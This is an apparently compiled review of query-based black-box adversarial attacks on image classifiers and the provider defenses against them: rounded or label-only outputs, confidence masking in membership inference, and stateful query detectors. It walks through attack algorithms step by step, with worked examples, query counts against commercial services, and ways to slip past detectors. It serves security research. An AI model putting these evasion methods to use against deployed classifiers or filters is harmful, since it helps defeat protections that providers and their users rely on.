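# Defenses against query-based black-box attacks and how attackers adapted to them

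## How an attacker fools a model it can only query

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In the usual demonstration, the input is a photograph and the change is too faint for a person to notice. Anyone who has a copy of the model can calculate such a change directly. But commercial providers mostly keep their models on their own servers, where customers can send inputs and read the answers but cannot inspect the model. In a query-based black-box attack, the attacker uses only those answers to build the adversarial example, sending a long series of trial inputs and tracking how the output changes.

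In the simplest setting, a customer opens an account with an image-classification service, uploads a picture and gets back one or more labels, often with a confidence score for each. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes an attacker who can submit any image to such a service, any number of times, but never obtains the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what it computes. Each new account requires something from the attacker, such as a phone number or a credit card.

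Let x be an image, written as a list of pixel values between 0 and 1, let y be its correct class, and let f(x, k) be the score the model gives to class k. A changed image x′ is an adversarial example for x if some class other than y has the highest score at x′ and the distance between x′ and x is at most ε, the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly use either the ℓ∞ distance, which is the largest change to any single pixel value, or the ℓ2 distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares of all the changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, a common choice, lets every pixel value change by up to about 13 steps on a scale of 0 to 255. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder.

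An attacker with white-box access knows everything about the model, including its weights, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. How much a black-box attacker can do depends on what the outputs contain. A score-based attack uses the numerical confidence scores. A hard-label attack, which many papers call "decision-based", uses only the predicted class. Some services fall between these cases, returning scores for only the top few classes. In *SoK*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 published attacks by what each one assumes about access. They found only one built for this middle case, although they consider it the most likely one for a deployed service.

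For an attacker who gets scores, the useful quantity is the margin:

M(x) = f(x, y) − (the highest f(x, k) among the other classes k)

A margin of 0.3 means that the correct class scores 0.3 higher than the next-highest class. When the margin is negative, another class scores higher than the correct one and the attack has succeeded. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) summarizes the standard score-based attack as a short loop in which the attacker generates a new candidate within the perturbation budget, queries the model with it, and keeps it if its margin is the lowest so far. The loop stops when the margin turns negative or the query allowance runs out.

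The problem is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, traces it to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and to attacks on linear spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute adversarial examples using gradients, given white-box access. Early black-box attackers trained a substitute model and attacked that. In 2017 Pin-Yu Chen and colleagues estimated gradients from queries to the target itself, and the Boundary Attack, the NES attack, HopSkipJump and the Square Attack followed within about two years. Much of the work since has aimed to reduce the number of queries. *ADBA* (2024) presents a hard-label attack that, with a small number of queries, beat four leading predecessors on six ImageNet models (ImageNet is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes).

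### Estimating the gradient

The gradient of the margin is a list with one number per pixel value, giving the rate at which the margin rises as that value rises. An attacker with white-box access can compute it in a single backward pass through the network. An attacker who can only query the model can estimate each number from the difference between two queries, one with that pixel value nudged up and one with it nudged down. This is too slow to be practical, because a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels takes 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406 queries for one gradient, and an attack needs many gradients.

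Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, nudged all the pixels at once instead, in random directions, using a technique called natural evolution strategies (NES). The attacker draws n random directions u₁, …, uₙ, each a list of normally distributed random numbers as long as the image, and queries two points along each: one a small distance forward and one the same distance back. The estimate is

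g = (1 / 2nσ) × Σ [M(x + σuᵢ) − M(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where σ sets the size of the nudge and the sum runs over all n directions. The bracket measures how much the margin changes along a direction. Multiplying it by uᵢ credits that change to the pixels that moved, in proportion to how far they moved. A single direction credits plenty of pixels wrongly, but the errors are random and tend to cancel, so the average over many directions approaches the true gradient.

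The attacker then moves every pixel value by a fixed amount η against the sign of its entry in g, which should lower the margin. If this leaves a value more than ε from the original, the attacker moves it back to that limit. The attacker then repeats the whole procedure from the new image.

Take an image of only two grey pixels, x = (0.50, 0.50), which the model scores 0.56 for "cat" and 0.44 for "dog". The margin is 0.12. The attacker sets σ = 0.01 and draws two directions, u₁ = (1, 0.5) and u₂ = (−0.5, 1). Four queries follow:

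| Query | Image sent | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| x + σu₁ | (0.510, 0.505) | 0.135 |
| x − σu₁ | (0.490, 0.495) | 0.105 |
| x + σu₂ | (0.495, 0.510) | 0.100 |
| x − σu₂ | (0.505, 0.490) | 0.140 |

The differences are 0.030 along u₁ and −0.040 along u₂. The weighted sum is 0.030 × (1, 0.5) − 0.040 × (−0.5, 1) = (0.050, −0.025), and dividing by 2nσ = 0.04 gives g = (1.25, −0.625). So the first pixel should get darker and the second lighter. With η = 0.01, the new image is (0.49, 0.51) and the margin falls to 0.09. The true gradient in this invented example is (2, −1), so the estimate has the right direction but the wrong length. The length doesn't matter because the step uses only the signs. If the gradient stays the same, four more steps bring the image to (0.45, 0.55) and the margin to −0.03, and the model answers "dog". Neither pixel has changed by more than 0.05.

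A real image has hundreds of thousands of values instead of two. Ilyas and colleagues used only 50 probes per estimate, with σ = 0.001, so each estimate was crude, but hundreds of steps based on such estimates were enough. They tested the attack on Inception v3, a widely used ImageNet classifier, with 1,000 test images, a randomly chosen target class for each and a budget of 0.05. It succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries, about a fiftieth of what the pixel-by-pixel method would need to estimate one gradient.

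### Following the decision boundary

An attacker who sees only labels cannot compute a margin. Nearly every small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label the same, so the attacker learns almost nothing from it. Boundary-following attacks instead start from an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and gradually move it closer to the original while keeping the label wrong.

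Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind that worked on large image classifiers. An untargeted attack starts from random pixel noise, and a targeted one starts from any picture of the target class. In each round, the attacker takes a small random step sideways, at a constant distance from the original image, and queries the result. If the label is still wrong, the attacker takes a smaller step straight towards the original and queries again. The attacker discards any step that restores the correct label. The result is a random walk along the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. Where the boundary is nearly flat, about half of the sideways steps should still produce a wrong label, so if far fewer do, the algorithm shortens them.

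The walk ends very close to the original image. On ResNet-50, another standard classifier, the Boundary Attack's changes were about half the size (in median squared distance) of those from a well-known white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. The Boundary Attack used about 1.2 million queries per image, but most of those go into the last refinements, and a change that people can hardly see takes far fewer. Brendel and colleagues also ran the attack on two models of the commercial service Clarifai, one that recognises brands and one that recognises celebrities, and ignored the scores that the service returned. The attack also worked on these models, but most of the changes were much larger than on the ImageNet models, and some left visible noise.

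HopSkipJump, from Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, spends its queries better. The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, even though a failure also tells the attacker where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump puts the failures to use, in rounds of three stages:

1. Binary search. The attacker queries the midpoint between the current misclassified image and the original, keeps whichever half of the line contains the change of label, and repeats. Ten queries cut the interval to about a thousandth of its length.
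2. Direction estimate. From this point on the boundary the attacker sends a batch of small random nudges, 100 in the first round and more later. Each one that gives a wrong label counts as +1 and each one that gives the correct label as −1. The average of the nudges, weighted by these signs, approximates the gradient direction.
3. Jump. The attacker moves in that direction, deeper into the misclassified region, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next binary search then pulls the image back towards the original.

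The direction estimate works like NES but keeps only the sign of each score difference. The binary search has to come first because it brings the input to the boundary, where roughly half the nudges fall on each side. Far from the boundary, all the nudges return the same label, so their average contains no information.

HopSkipJump needed far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel images, 1,000 queries brought it to a median ℓ2 distance of 0.56 from the original on one standard network, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack. When distance was measured in ℓ∞, about 70% of HopSkipJump's images were within 8/255 of their originals after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to reach the same percentage.

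### Random search

The third family makes a random change, checks whether the margin fell, and keeps the change if it did, with no estimation step. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) is efficient because of the kind of random change it uses. It first covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by +ε or −ε. In every later round it picks a square at a random position, sets each colour channel inside it to +ε or −ε relative to the original, queries the model with the result, and keeps the square only if the margin falls. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, from about 50 pixels wide to about 3 for a 224 by 224 pixel image and a limit of 10,000 queries.

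Almost every pixel therefore stays at the edge of the perturbation budget throughout, and the search only chooses which way to push each patch. Squares work well because most image classifiers of that period process a picture through small square filters, and a solid patch fully disturbs more filters than the same number of scattered pixels. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, changing random scattered pixels took 401 queries on average, squares with random signs inside took 153, and squares with one sign per colour channel took 73.

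With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, the attack failed on at most 0.3% of 1,000 ImageNet images. Successful attacks took an average of 197 queries against Inception v3, 73 against ResNet-50 and 31 against the older VGG-16. The median for VGG-16 was one query, so the opening stripes alone were enough for at least half of the images. These attacks were untargeted, so their query counts aren't directly comparable to the 11,550 queries of the targeted NES attack, but 73 queries would still be hard for a provider to notice.

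### Near-copies and small differences

In their ordinary form, all three families send the service a stream of nearly identical images. A typical NES probe with σ = 0.001 changes a pixel value by about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Every candidate in a Square Attack lies within ε of the same original and differs from the best image so far only inside one square. A boundary walk starts far from the original, but its steps shorten as it gets closer, and HopSkipJump sends batches of slightly altered copies of a single image. Chen and colleagues argue that this similarity is hard to avoid because each round changes the image only a little, and because an attacker who wants to know the slope or the boundary at a point has to sample close to that point. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023) make the same observation in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are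 Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Every detector that stores past queries and looks for close matches relies on this similarity, since an ordinary customer seldom has a reason to upload thousands of near-copies of one photograph.

The attacks also depend on small differences between answers. In the two-pixel example, the attacker had to tell a margin of 0.105 from one of 0.135. With σ = 0.001 instead of 0.01, the gap would have been 0.003. The Square Attack only needs to know which of two margins is lower, but the margins tend to get closer as the squares shrink. Hard-label attacks rely on a label that flips between two almost identical images. If the provider blurs or falsifies differences this small, the attacker may step in the wrong direction, while an honest customer who wants to know whether the picture shows a cat may never notice.

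### Attacks that skip the queries

A transfer attack avoids repeatedly querying the target. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model for the same task, uses white-box methods to build an adversarial image against the substitute, and sends that image to the target. This often works because models trained for the same task tend to make some of the same mistakes, even when their training data differ.

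It is hard to say in general how often examples built on a substitute model also fool the target. According to Suya and colleagues, success depends on how closely the substitute's decision boundaries match the target's, and on whether the attack finds weaknesses the models share or quirks of the substitute. Liu and colleagues built examples against several substitutes at once and reached success rates of up to 100% in some settings, but only 18% of the examples transferred in their targeted attack on Clarifai. An attacker with query access can also use a hybrid attack, which starts a query attack from a transferred image or uses the target's outputs to improve the substitute.

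A pure transfer attack gives the provider no series of near-identical queries to detect, because the attacker sends only one image. Adding noise to the scores or rounding them makes no difference, since the attacker never needed them, and a cap on queries doesn't stop someone who sends one. Chen and colleagues concede that query monitoring by definition cannot detect such an attack, and propose pairing monitoring with a model trained to resist transferred examples. Building the substitute may itself take queries, if the attacker uses the target's answers as training labels, but those queries can be ordinary, varied pictures. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) likewise reports that monitoring only slows down an attacker who actively probes the model, and doesn't prevent one from training a substitute on benign queries and attacking it offline. Even a perfect defense against query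 attacks would therefore leave the model's underlying weakness in place, and its value depends on how much less effective transfer attacks are than query attacks against that model.

### What the provider controls, and the attacker's reply

A provider can try to make the model itself more robust, usually by training it on adversarial examples, but this takes a lot of computation and tends to lower accuracy on ordinary inputs. The provider can also choose whether the service returns every score, the top few, or only a label. It can make the scores less exact by rounding them, adding noise, or deliberately distorting them while leaving the top label unchanged. It can also control who may send queries and how often, through prices, rate limits, account checks, and refusals or bans when a run of queries looks like an attack. Each of these measures makes the service worse for some honest customers,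 because some want precise scores and some upload similar pictures for good reasons.

Any of these defenses can easily look strong when tested against existing attacks that haven't been adapted to it. A detector tuned to near-copies will catch a standard NES attack, which was designed without any detector in mind. The provider needs to know how the defense fares against an adaptive attack, which is designed or tuned for that specific defense. An attacker who suspects a detector of near-copies can spread the queries further apart or transform each image before sending it, though each query then yields less information. NIST describes a history of defenses that did well against weak attackers and then failed against stronger ones, and asks for tests against strong adaptive attacks. Fu and colleagues judge that researchers have done this mostly in the white-box setting and have largely neglected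 adaptive black-box attacks.

An adaptive attacker does not need white-box access. An attacker can know that a service compares each image with earlier ones without knowing the model's weights. A published paper may describe the defense, or the attacker may infer it when the service refuses some queries and answers others.

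## Returning only labels, top classes or rounded scores

Score-based attacks rely on seeing how a model's scores change when the image changes, so the simplest defense is to limit the scores the model returns. A provider can round them, return them only for the k highest-ranked classes (top-k output), or return only the name of the top class. These defenses don't require retraining the model or storing queries, and many services limit their output anyway for reasons other than security. Google's Cloud Vision service draws on tens of thousands of labels, and Suya and colleagues point out that an honest customer has little use for a score on each one. Clarifai returns scores for at most 200 classes, and Google Photos tags pictures without showing any scores.

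### Rounded scores

Suppose a model gives an image a score of 0.5612 for "cat" and gives a slightly altered copy 0.5609. An attacker running a random search would keep the alteration because it lowered the score. But if the service rounds scores to two decimals, both are 0.56 and the attacker sees no difference.

An attacker can recover the difference by averaging the answers to many queries. Before each query, the attacker adds a small random offset to the image, sized to shift the score by a random amount between −0.005 and +0.005, a range equal to one rounding step. The first image's score then falls between 0.5562 and 0.5662. In 12% of queries it is above 0.565 and is returned as 0.57, and in the rest it is returned as 0.56. The average answer is 0.88 × 0.56 + 0.12 × 0.57 = 0.5612, which is the exact score before rounding. For the altered copy, 9% of queries return 0.57 and the average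 is 0.5609.

This takes many more queries than reading the scores directly. With fresh offsets every time, the attacker needs about 830 queries per image before the gap between 12% and 9% reaches twice its standard error. Using the same offsets on both images takes far fewer. The two answers then differ only in the 3% of cases where the higher-scoring image rounds up and the other doesn't. A hundred pairs give a 95% chance of seeing at least one such case, so the attacker needs about 200 queries for a comparison that would take two with exact scores. These figures hold if an offset shifts both scores equally, which is roughly true for near-identical images, and if the attacker has found offsets of the right size. Much smaller offsets would leave every answer at 0.56.

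Often the attacker can take bigger steps instead of averaging. In the two-pixel example of the previous section, nudges with σ = 0.01 produced margins of 0.105 and 0.135, and that gap of 0.03 is still visible after rounding to two decimals. Rounded scores also can't protect a model better than labels alone, because rounding leaves the winning label in place and an attacker can ignore the scores and run a hard-label attack.

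### Scores for the top classes only

Returning only the top k classes mainly obstructs targeted attacks. An attacker who wants a photograph of skiers classified as "dog" has to raise the score for "dog", but the service doesn't return that score.

Ilyas and colleagues got around this in 2018 with an attack that starts from a photograph of a dog, for which the service does return a "dog" score, and gradually turns it into the picture of the skiers. The attacker tightens the limit on how far any pixel value may differ from the skiing picture, as long as "dog" stays on the list. The attacker then uses NES, the gradient estimate from random nudges, to raise the "dog" score again, which makes room to tighten the limit further. This repeats as the limit shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, at first by 0.001 at a time. If "dog" falls off the list, the attacker tries a smaller NES step. If that fails too, the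 attacker loosens the limit a little and tightens it more slowly from then on.

In the hardest version tested, k = 1, the service returns a single label with its score. Against Inception v3, the attack succeeded on 93.6% of 1,000 images, with a median of 49,624 queries. With all the scores available, it had succeeded on 99.2%, with a median of 11,550 queries, so hiding every score but one roughly quadrupled the queries needed but only slightly lowered the success rate.

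The same method worked on Google Cloud Vision, which was harder to attack than a laboratory model because Google published no full list of labels, the number of labels returned varied from image to image, and the scores didn't behave like probabilities. Starting from a photograph of a dog, Ilyas and colleagues produced an image that looked like the skiers but that the service labelled "dog" with a score of 91%. The service also still returned "snow" (84%) and "winter" (67%). They allowed a perturbation budget of 0.1, twice the one in their ImageNet tests. They showed only this image and gave no query count, so the test proves that the attack was possible on a commercial service, but not how often it would succeed or how many queries it would take. The service returned scores for up to ten labels, so this was not a label-only attack, although it is sometimes taken for one.

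An attacker who sees only top-k scores may do best to ignore them. Suya and colleagues adapted the Square Attack to the k = 1 setting, where the model returns only the top class and its score, and allowed up to 100,000 queries per image. Their version clearly beat the NES method but mostly lost to SignFlip, a hard-label attack that ignores the score. The score should help an attacker, and they conclude that nobody has yet worked out how to use it well. Until someone does, a provider that also withholds the top score gains little protection against the best existing attacks.

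### A score made out of labels

With labels alone, the attacker can build a substitute for the missing score. Ilyas and colleagues made many copies of the current image with slight random changes and used the share that the model assigned to the target class. If the target is "dog" and 30 of 50 copies get that label, the substitute score is 0.60. If a small step raises the count to 34, the score rises to 0.68 and the step probably helped. When a service returns several labels in order, a copy counts for more the higher "dog" ranks. The attacker then uses the substitute score in the same two-move procedure as before.

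Like HopSkipJump's nudges, the copies are informative only near the decision boundary. The tightening move keeps the image there as a side effect, because it pushes the image towards the point where the model only just returns "dog".

The method uses 50 probes for each gradient estimate, and each probe now needs 50 queries, so an estimate takes 2,500 queries instead of 50. In a test on 100 images with only the top label visible, the attack succeeded 90% of the time and took a median of 2.7 million queries, 54 times as many as with one score visible and 234 times as many as with all scores visible. In 2018, a provider could therefore reasonably believe that returning only labels would prevent most people from carrying out targeted attacks.

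### Ten labels locate the boundary

HopSkipJump's binary search uses labels more efficiently than counting copies does, since ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish 1,024 possibilities.

In the two-pixel model, the original image (0.50, 0.50) is a "cat". If the attacker also has the image (0.40, 0.60), which the model labels "dog", the label must change somewhere on the line between them. The attacker queries the halfway point and gets "dog", so the change lies in the first half. The quarter point gives "cat", which places the change between 25% and 50% of the way along. Each further query halves the interval. After ten queries in total, the attacker knows that the label changes between 39.94% and 40.04% of the way, an interval 1/1,024 the length of the line. The true point is at 40%, the image (0.46, 0.54).

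The distance to that point can stand in for the missing score. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) uses a linear model, the simplest kind of classifier, to explain why. The model computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights and b a constant, and converts the result into a score between 0 and 1. The straight-line distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x + b| divided by the length of w. The attacker doesn't know w, but its length is the same for every image, so ranking images by distance gives the same order as ranking them by confidence. A neural network isn't linear, but earlier work suggests that it often behaves almost like a linear model close to real data. To that extent, an attacker who sees only labels can still recover the confidence scores, though more slowly.

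### From labels to a direction

The attacker also needs to know which way to move. HopSkipJump finds out by averaging random nudges, each weighted by the label it gets. Guo, Yadlapalli and colleagues (2021), in *PredCoin*, write the estimate as

direction = (1 / B) × Σ φ(x + δu) u

where the sum runs over B random nudges u, δ is a small step size, and φ is +1 if the model misclassifies the nudged image and −1 if it doesn't. At the boundary point (0.46, 0.54), four nudges might give:

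| Nudge u | Answer | φ | φ × u |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | cat | −1 | (−1, −0.5) |
| (−0.5, 1) | dog | +1 | (−0.5, 1) |
| (0.2, 1) | dog | +1 | (0.2, 1) |
| (0.8, −0.6) | cat | −1 | (−0.8, 0.6) |

The last column adds up to (−2.1, 2.1), which averages to (−0.525, 0.525) over the four queries. This estimate means darkening the first pixel and lightening the second by the same amount. The direction that reaches "dog" fastest in this model is (−2, 1), so the estimate from four labels is off by about 18 degrees.

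Sign-OPT, another hard-label attack of the same period, draws 200 random directions per estimate. For each one, the attacker tilts the current search direction slightly toward it and checks the label at the distance where the boundary lay before the tilt. A wrong label means that the boundary is closer along the tilted direction, so one query shows whether a tilt helps, without a new binary search.

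Guo and colleagues proposed PredCoin to spoil this kind of average. A small second network uses the model's internal scores to classify each query as part of an attack or not. If it flags a query, the service returns the second-best class half of the time. The +1s and −1s then become random, and their sum tends towards zero. The second network is right for at least 97% of inputs, so by their calculation the model should lose at most 1.5 percentage points of accuracy. PredCoin held up well against four hard-label attacks, even with 50,000 queries, and against attackers who knew how it worked. However, the attacks that now need the fewest queries came later and don't compute this average. Guo and colleagues also discuss an earlier proposal by HopSkipJump's inventors to answer "unknown" whenever the model's confidence is low. They report that it stops targeted attacks but fails against untargeted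 ones.

### Twenty queries on a commercial service

The newer attacks instead restrict the search to changes that push every pixel value by the same amount r, some up and some down, so a direction is just a list of plus and minus signs. RayS, from 2020, flips the signs in one large block, checks whether the decision boundary is closer in the new direction, keeps the flip if it is, then moves on to smaller blocks. ADBA saves queries by comparing two candidate directions at the same r. If only one fools the model, that one is better, and the comparison has taken only two queries.

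*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, January 2026) presented DPAttack, which gains most of its advantage from the starting pattern it chooses before sending any queries. Earlier attacks started from random noise, another picture, or a pattern consisting entirely of plus signs. DPAttack divides the original photograph into small square blocks and uses the calculation behind JPEG compression to measure how strongly coarse and fine patterns vary across them. It then generates random noise with the same mix of patterns and keeps only the sign of each value. Liu and colleagues had found that several standard models are most sensitive to noise in the frequency bands where ordinary photographs vary most, so the attacker can use the photograph as a rough guide to which noise will be effective.

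On ResNet-50, the boundary lay at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078 along DPAttack's starting direction, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's. With a perturbation budget of 0.05, DPAttack begins close to its goal. It then flips signs as RayS does, but treats each run of equal signs as one unit so that it doesn't break up its starting pattern. For an ImageNet picture, this leaves 6,000 to 20,000 units to search, depending on the block size, instead of about 150,000 pixel values.

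In untargeted attacks with that budget, DPAttack fooled ResNet-50 on 55% of 200 ImageNet images within 50 queries, compared with 22.5% for ADBA and 6% for HopSkipJump. Within 1,000 queries, the success rates were 97.5%, 93.5% and 20.5%, respectively. When allowed up to 3,000 queries, DPAttack succeeded on every image, using a median of 39 queries.

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services, using random ImageNet photographs and ADBA for comparison. These are the results for a budget of 0.05, where the medians count successful attacks only:

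| Service | ADBA: success | ADBA: median queries | DPAttack: success | DPAttack: median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% | 61 | 100% | 23 |
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% | 26 | 100% | 21 |
| Tencent | 33% | 25 | 75% | 23 |
| Baidu | 65% | 25 | 90% | 21 |

With a budget of 0.1, DPAttack succeeded at least 97% of the time on all four services, with medians of 15 to 17 queries.

These attacks were untargeted, which matters more on a labelling service than on an ImageNet model because the service's labels overlap. In 2018, Google's labels for the doctored skiing picture included both "dog" at 91% and "dog like mammal" at 87%. If a swap between two such labels counts as a success, some of these successes are harmless. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter needs a particular kind of wrong answer, and the table doesn't show how many queries that would take. Liu and colleagues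 say that targeted attacks are harder and that their starting pattern may do little to steer an image towards a chosen class. Still, the table is strong evidence that hiding scores doesn't keep a commercial classifier safe from untargeted attacks.

### Confidence masking in privacy research

Privacy researchers tried the same defense against a different attack, and it failed in much the same way. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained the model on cancer patients, membership alone reveals a diagnosis. The usual attack works because models tend to be more confident about records they were trained on. Several defenses therefore disguised the confidence scores but left the predicted label unchanged, which Choquette-Choo and colleagues named "confidence masking".

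MemGuard, from 2019, was a leading example. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested it on a model trained on 10,000 customers' purchase histories. The attacker had to tell training records from outside records, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a defense, an attack that used the scores was right 86.1% of the time. MemGuard cut that to 50.0%, the same as guessing. They then tried an attack that used only labels. It made 10,000 noisy copies of each record and counted how often the label stayed the same, on the theory that training records lie further from the decision boundary. This attack was right 87.4% of the time, with or without MemGuard.

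A simpler check is an attack that sends the record once and guesses "not a member" if the model gets it wrong. This guess was right 67.1% of the time on the same model. A score-based attack that does worse has been misled by the altered scores, because the labels alone contain enough information to beat it. Choquette-Choo and colleagues attribute MemGuard's good reputation to tests with attacks tuned on undefended models, and recommend running the one-query guess routinely. They expect rounded or shortened score lists to fail against label-only attacks too, but they argue this from how those defenses work and didn't test it. Their models were also small and badly overfitted, which makes membership easier to detect.

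In *Overconfidence is a Dangerous Thing* (2023), Zitao Chen and Karthik Pattabiraman argue that MemGuard fails because labels also leak information about the training data. Their defense, HAMP, therefore trains the model to be less confident as well as changing its scores. It replaces the model's real scores for each query with scores the model gave to random noise, rearranged to keep the classes in the same order. In their tests, HAMP reduced the average share of training records that attacks identified from 13.48% to 0.8% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.1 percentage points.

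In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) attacked HAMP using only labels and recovered part of what it had hidden. They simulated the records most at risk by giving some training images wrong labels, which a model can only memorize. On these, the label-only attack identified over ten percentage points more of the training records than a strong score-based attack did. It still found less than half of what the score-based attack found once they switched off HAMP's score substitution, so the substitution did keep some information from the label-only attack. They suspect that more intensive label-only attacks would close the gap.

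*Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues, August 2026) reproduced the result. The attacker makes 18 versions of an image, with or without a flip and with a shift of zero or four pixels in each direction, and notes whether the model labels each one correctly. A simple statistical model, fitted on other networks whose training data the attacker knows, uses the 18 yes-or-no answers to guess whether the image was in the training data. At a setting where it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of images from outside the training data, the attack correctly identified 28.5% of the mislabelled training images. Modi and colleagues then ran it against their own defense, which changes what the model learns by dropping suspicious records during training but does not alter the model's output. The attack found 0.95%.

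### What the provider gains

Returning only labels disables score-based attacks such as NES and the Square Attack in their ordinary form. The attacker has to switch to a hard-label method, which usually takes more queries.

Attackers need more queries when a model returns only labels, but how many more depends on the year and the attacker's goal. For targeted attacks in 2018, removing all scores multiplied the median number of queries by 234. For untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, the increase is now small. The Square Attack, which uses scores, needed an average of 73 queries with a perturbation budget of 0.05, while DPAttack, which uses only labels, needed 180. The ratio of about 2.5 is rough because the two attacks were tested on different images, but it is far below 234. Not all of this drop is progress by attackers, because the 2018 figure is for targeted attacks, which remain harder.

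Changing the model itself hinders DPAttack more than restricting what the model returns. Against an ImageNet model trained on adversarial examples, the attack succeeded on only 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries, about half its rate against the ordinary ResNet-50. Liu and colleagues describe reliance on label-only access as "security through obscurity".

Withholding scores also makes the service less useful to honest customers. For example, a website that receives only labels can't publish images when the model is sure and send them to a human reviewer when it isn't. Attackers have to send more queries without scores, but this helps the provider mainly if someone is monitoring them. The 2026 attack on Google's service used about 20 queries.

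## The 2019 detector that watched each account for similar queries

A provider that returns only labels still sees every query, and in 2019 Chen and colleagues built a defense that uses this query history. Earlier detectors had examined each input on its own, usually checking whether it looked unlike normal data, which proved difficult to do reliably. Chen and colleagues instead searched the sequence of queries for the near-copies that query attacks send. This kind of defense, which stores past queries and flags new ones that fit the pattern of an attack, is called a stateful detector.

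### A precursor against model theft

Researchers had already tracked queries to catch model theft, in which an attacker sends a model many inputs and trains a copy on the answers. *PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2018) measured how far each new query lay from the same client's earlier queries in the same predicted class. For ordinary clients, these distances roughly followed a bell curve. Attackers at the time made many of their inputs by changing earlier ones by a fixed amount, so certain distances kept recurring. Once PRADA has more than 100 distances, it uses a standard statistical test to check whether they fit a bell curve and raises an alarm if the fit is poor.

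On a model that reads handwritten digits, PRADA caught two theft attacks within 140 queries and a slower one after 5,560, with no false alarms. On a traffic-sign model, it missed one attack at the setting with no false alarms. A stricter setting caught that attack but also flagged clients who sent a series of photographs of the same sign, as a self-driving car would. Juuti and colleagues estimated that an attacker who knew the method could hide by adding at least 3 to 10 dummy queries for each useful one, or by splitting the queries among several accounts. *D-ADD* (2025) reports that PRADA also misses later theft attacks such as KnockoffNets, which can use ordinary pictures from other datasets.

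Juuti and colleagues suggested using a similar defense against attackers who build adversarial examples through queries. As far as Chen and colleagues knew, theirs was the first detector to do this.

### How the detector works

The detector keeps a separate record of each account's past queries. A small neural network, the encoder, turns each image into a list of 256 numbers, and the detector stores and compares these lists instead of the images. Comparing pixels directly would be easy to evade, because a small shift or rotation can change many pixel values while hardly changing what the picture shows. Storing whole images would also take more space and create privacy risks.

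Chen and colleagues trained the encoder on pairs of images. Some pairs consisted of an image and an altered copy, for example one that was rotated or brighter, and others consisted of two different images. The training minimised a contrastive loss, a formula that penalises the encoder for placing similar images far apart or different images close together:

L = ‖e₁ − e₂‖² + max(0, m² − ‖e₃ − e₄‖²)

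Here e₁ and e₂ are the encodings of an image and its altered copy, e₃ and e₄ are the encodings of two different images, and the bars stand for straight-line distance. The margin m was √10, or about 3.16. If the encodings of two different images are only 2 apart, the second term is 10 − 4 = 6, and training pushes them apart. If they are more than 3.16 apart, the term is zero and training no longer pushes them apart.

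When a query arrives, the detector finds the 50 stored encodings closest to the query's encoding and averages their distances from it. If the average is below a threshold, the provider bans the account and clears its stored encodings. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector would flag 0.1% of the training images if someone sent them all in random order. They chose 50 neighbours as a compromise. With fewer, the threshold has to be much lower to keep false alarms at 0.1%, so an attacker can send images that are closer to each other without being flagged. Using more than 50 hardly raises the threshold, and the detector needs more queries before it can flag anything.

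A false positive rate of 0.1% means 50 flags in a stream of 50,000 images, and an honest customer could lose an account over each one. Chen and colleagues concede that a real service may need a lower rate. Their estimate also assumes that honest customers send unrelated pictures. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, point out that any detector that relies on similarity may flag a customer who uploads stills from a security camera as an attacker.

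### At most one detection per 51 queries

Chen and colleagues tested the detector on CIFAR-10 with a model that returned only labels. The attacker had to reach a randomly chosen target class within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. Both attacks they tried succeeded every time. The label-only version of NES, which estimates each score from the labels of 50 nearby copies, took an average of 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377 detections, while the Boundary Attack took 14,720 queries and triggered 288. The attacker would have lost an account with each detection.

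These detection counts depend almost entirely on the number of queries. The detector needs 50 stored queries before it can make a comparison, and each detection empties the store, so it can fire at most once every 51 queries. Dividing the query counts by 51 gives about 6,376 for NES and 289 for the Boundary Attack, almost exactly the numbers reported. The encoder therefore recognised both attacks about as well as the design allowed, but an attack that needs fewer queries causes fewer detections, and one that finishes within 50 queries causes none. DPAttack, the 2026 label-only attack described in the previous section, needed a median of 39 queries for untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, so at least half of its runs would have ended before this detector made its first comparison.

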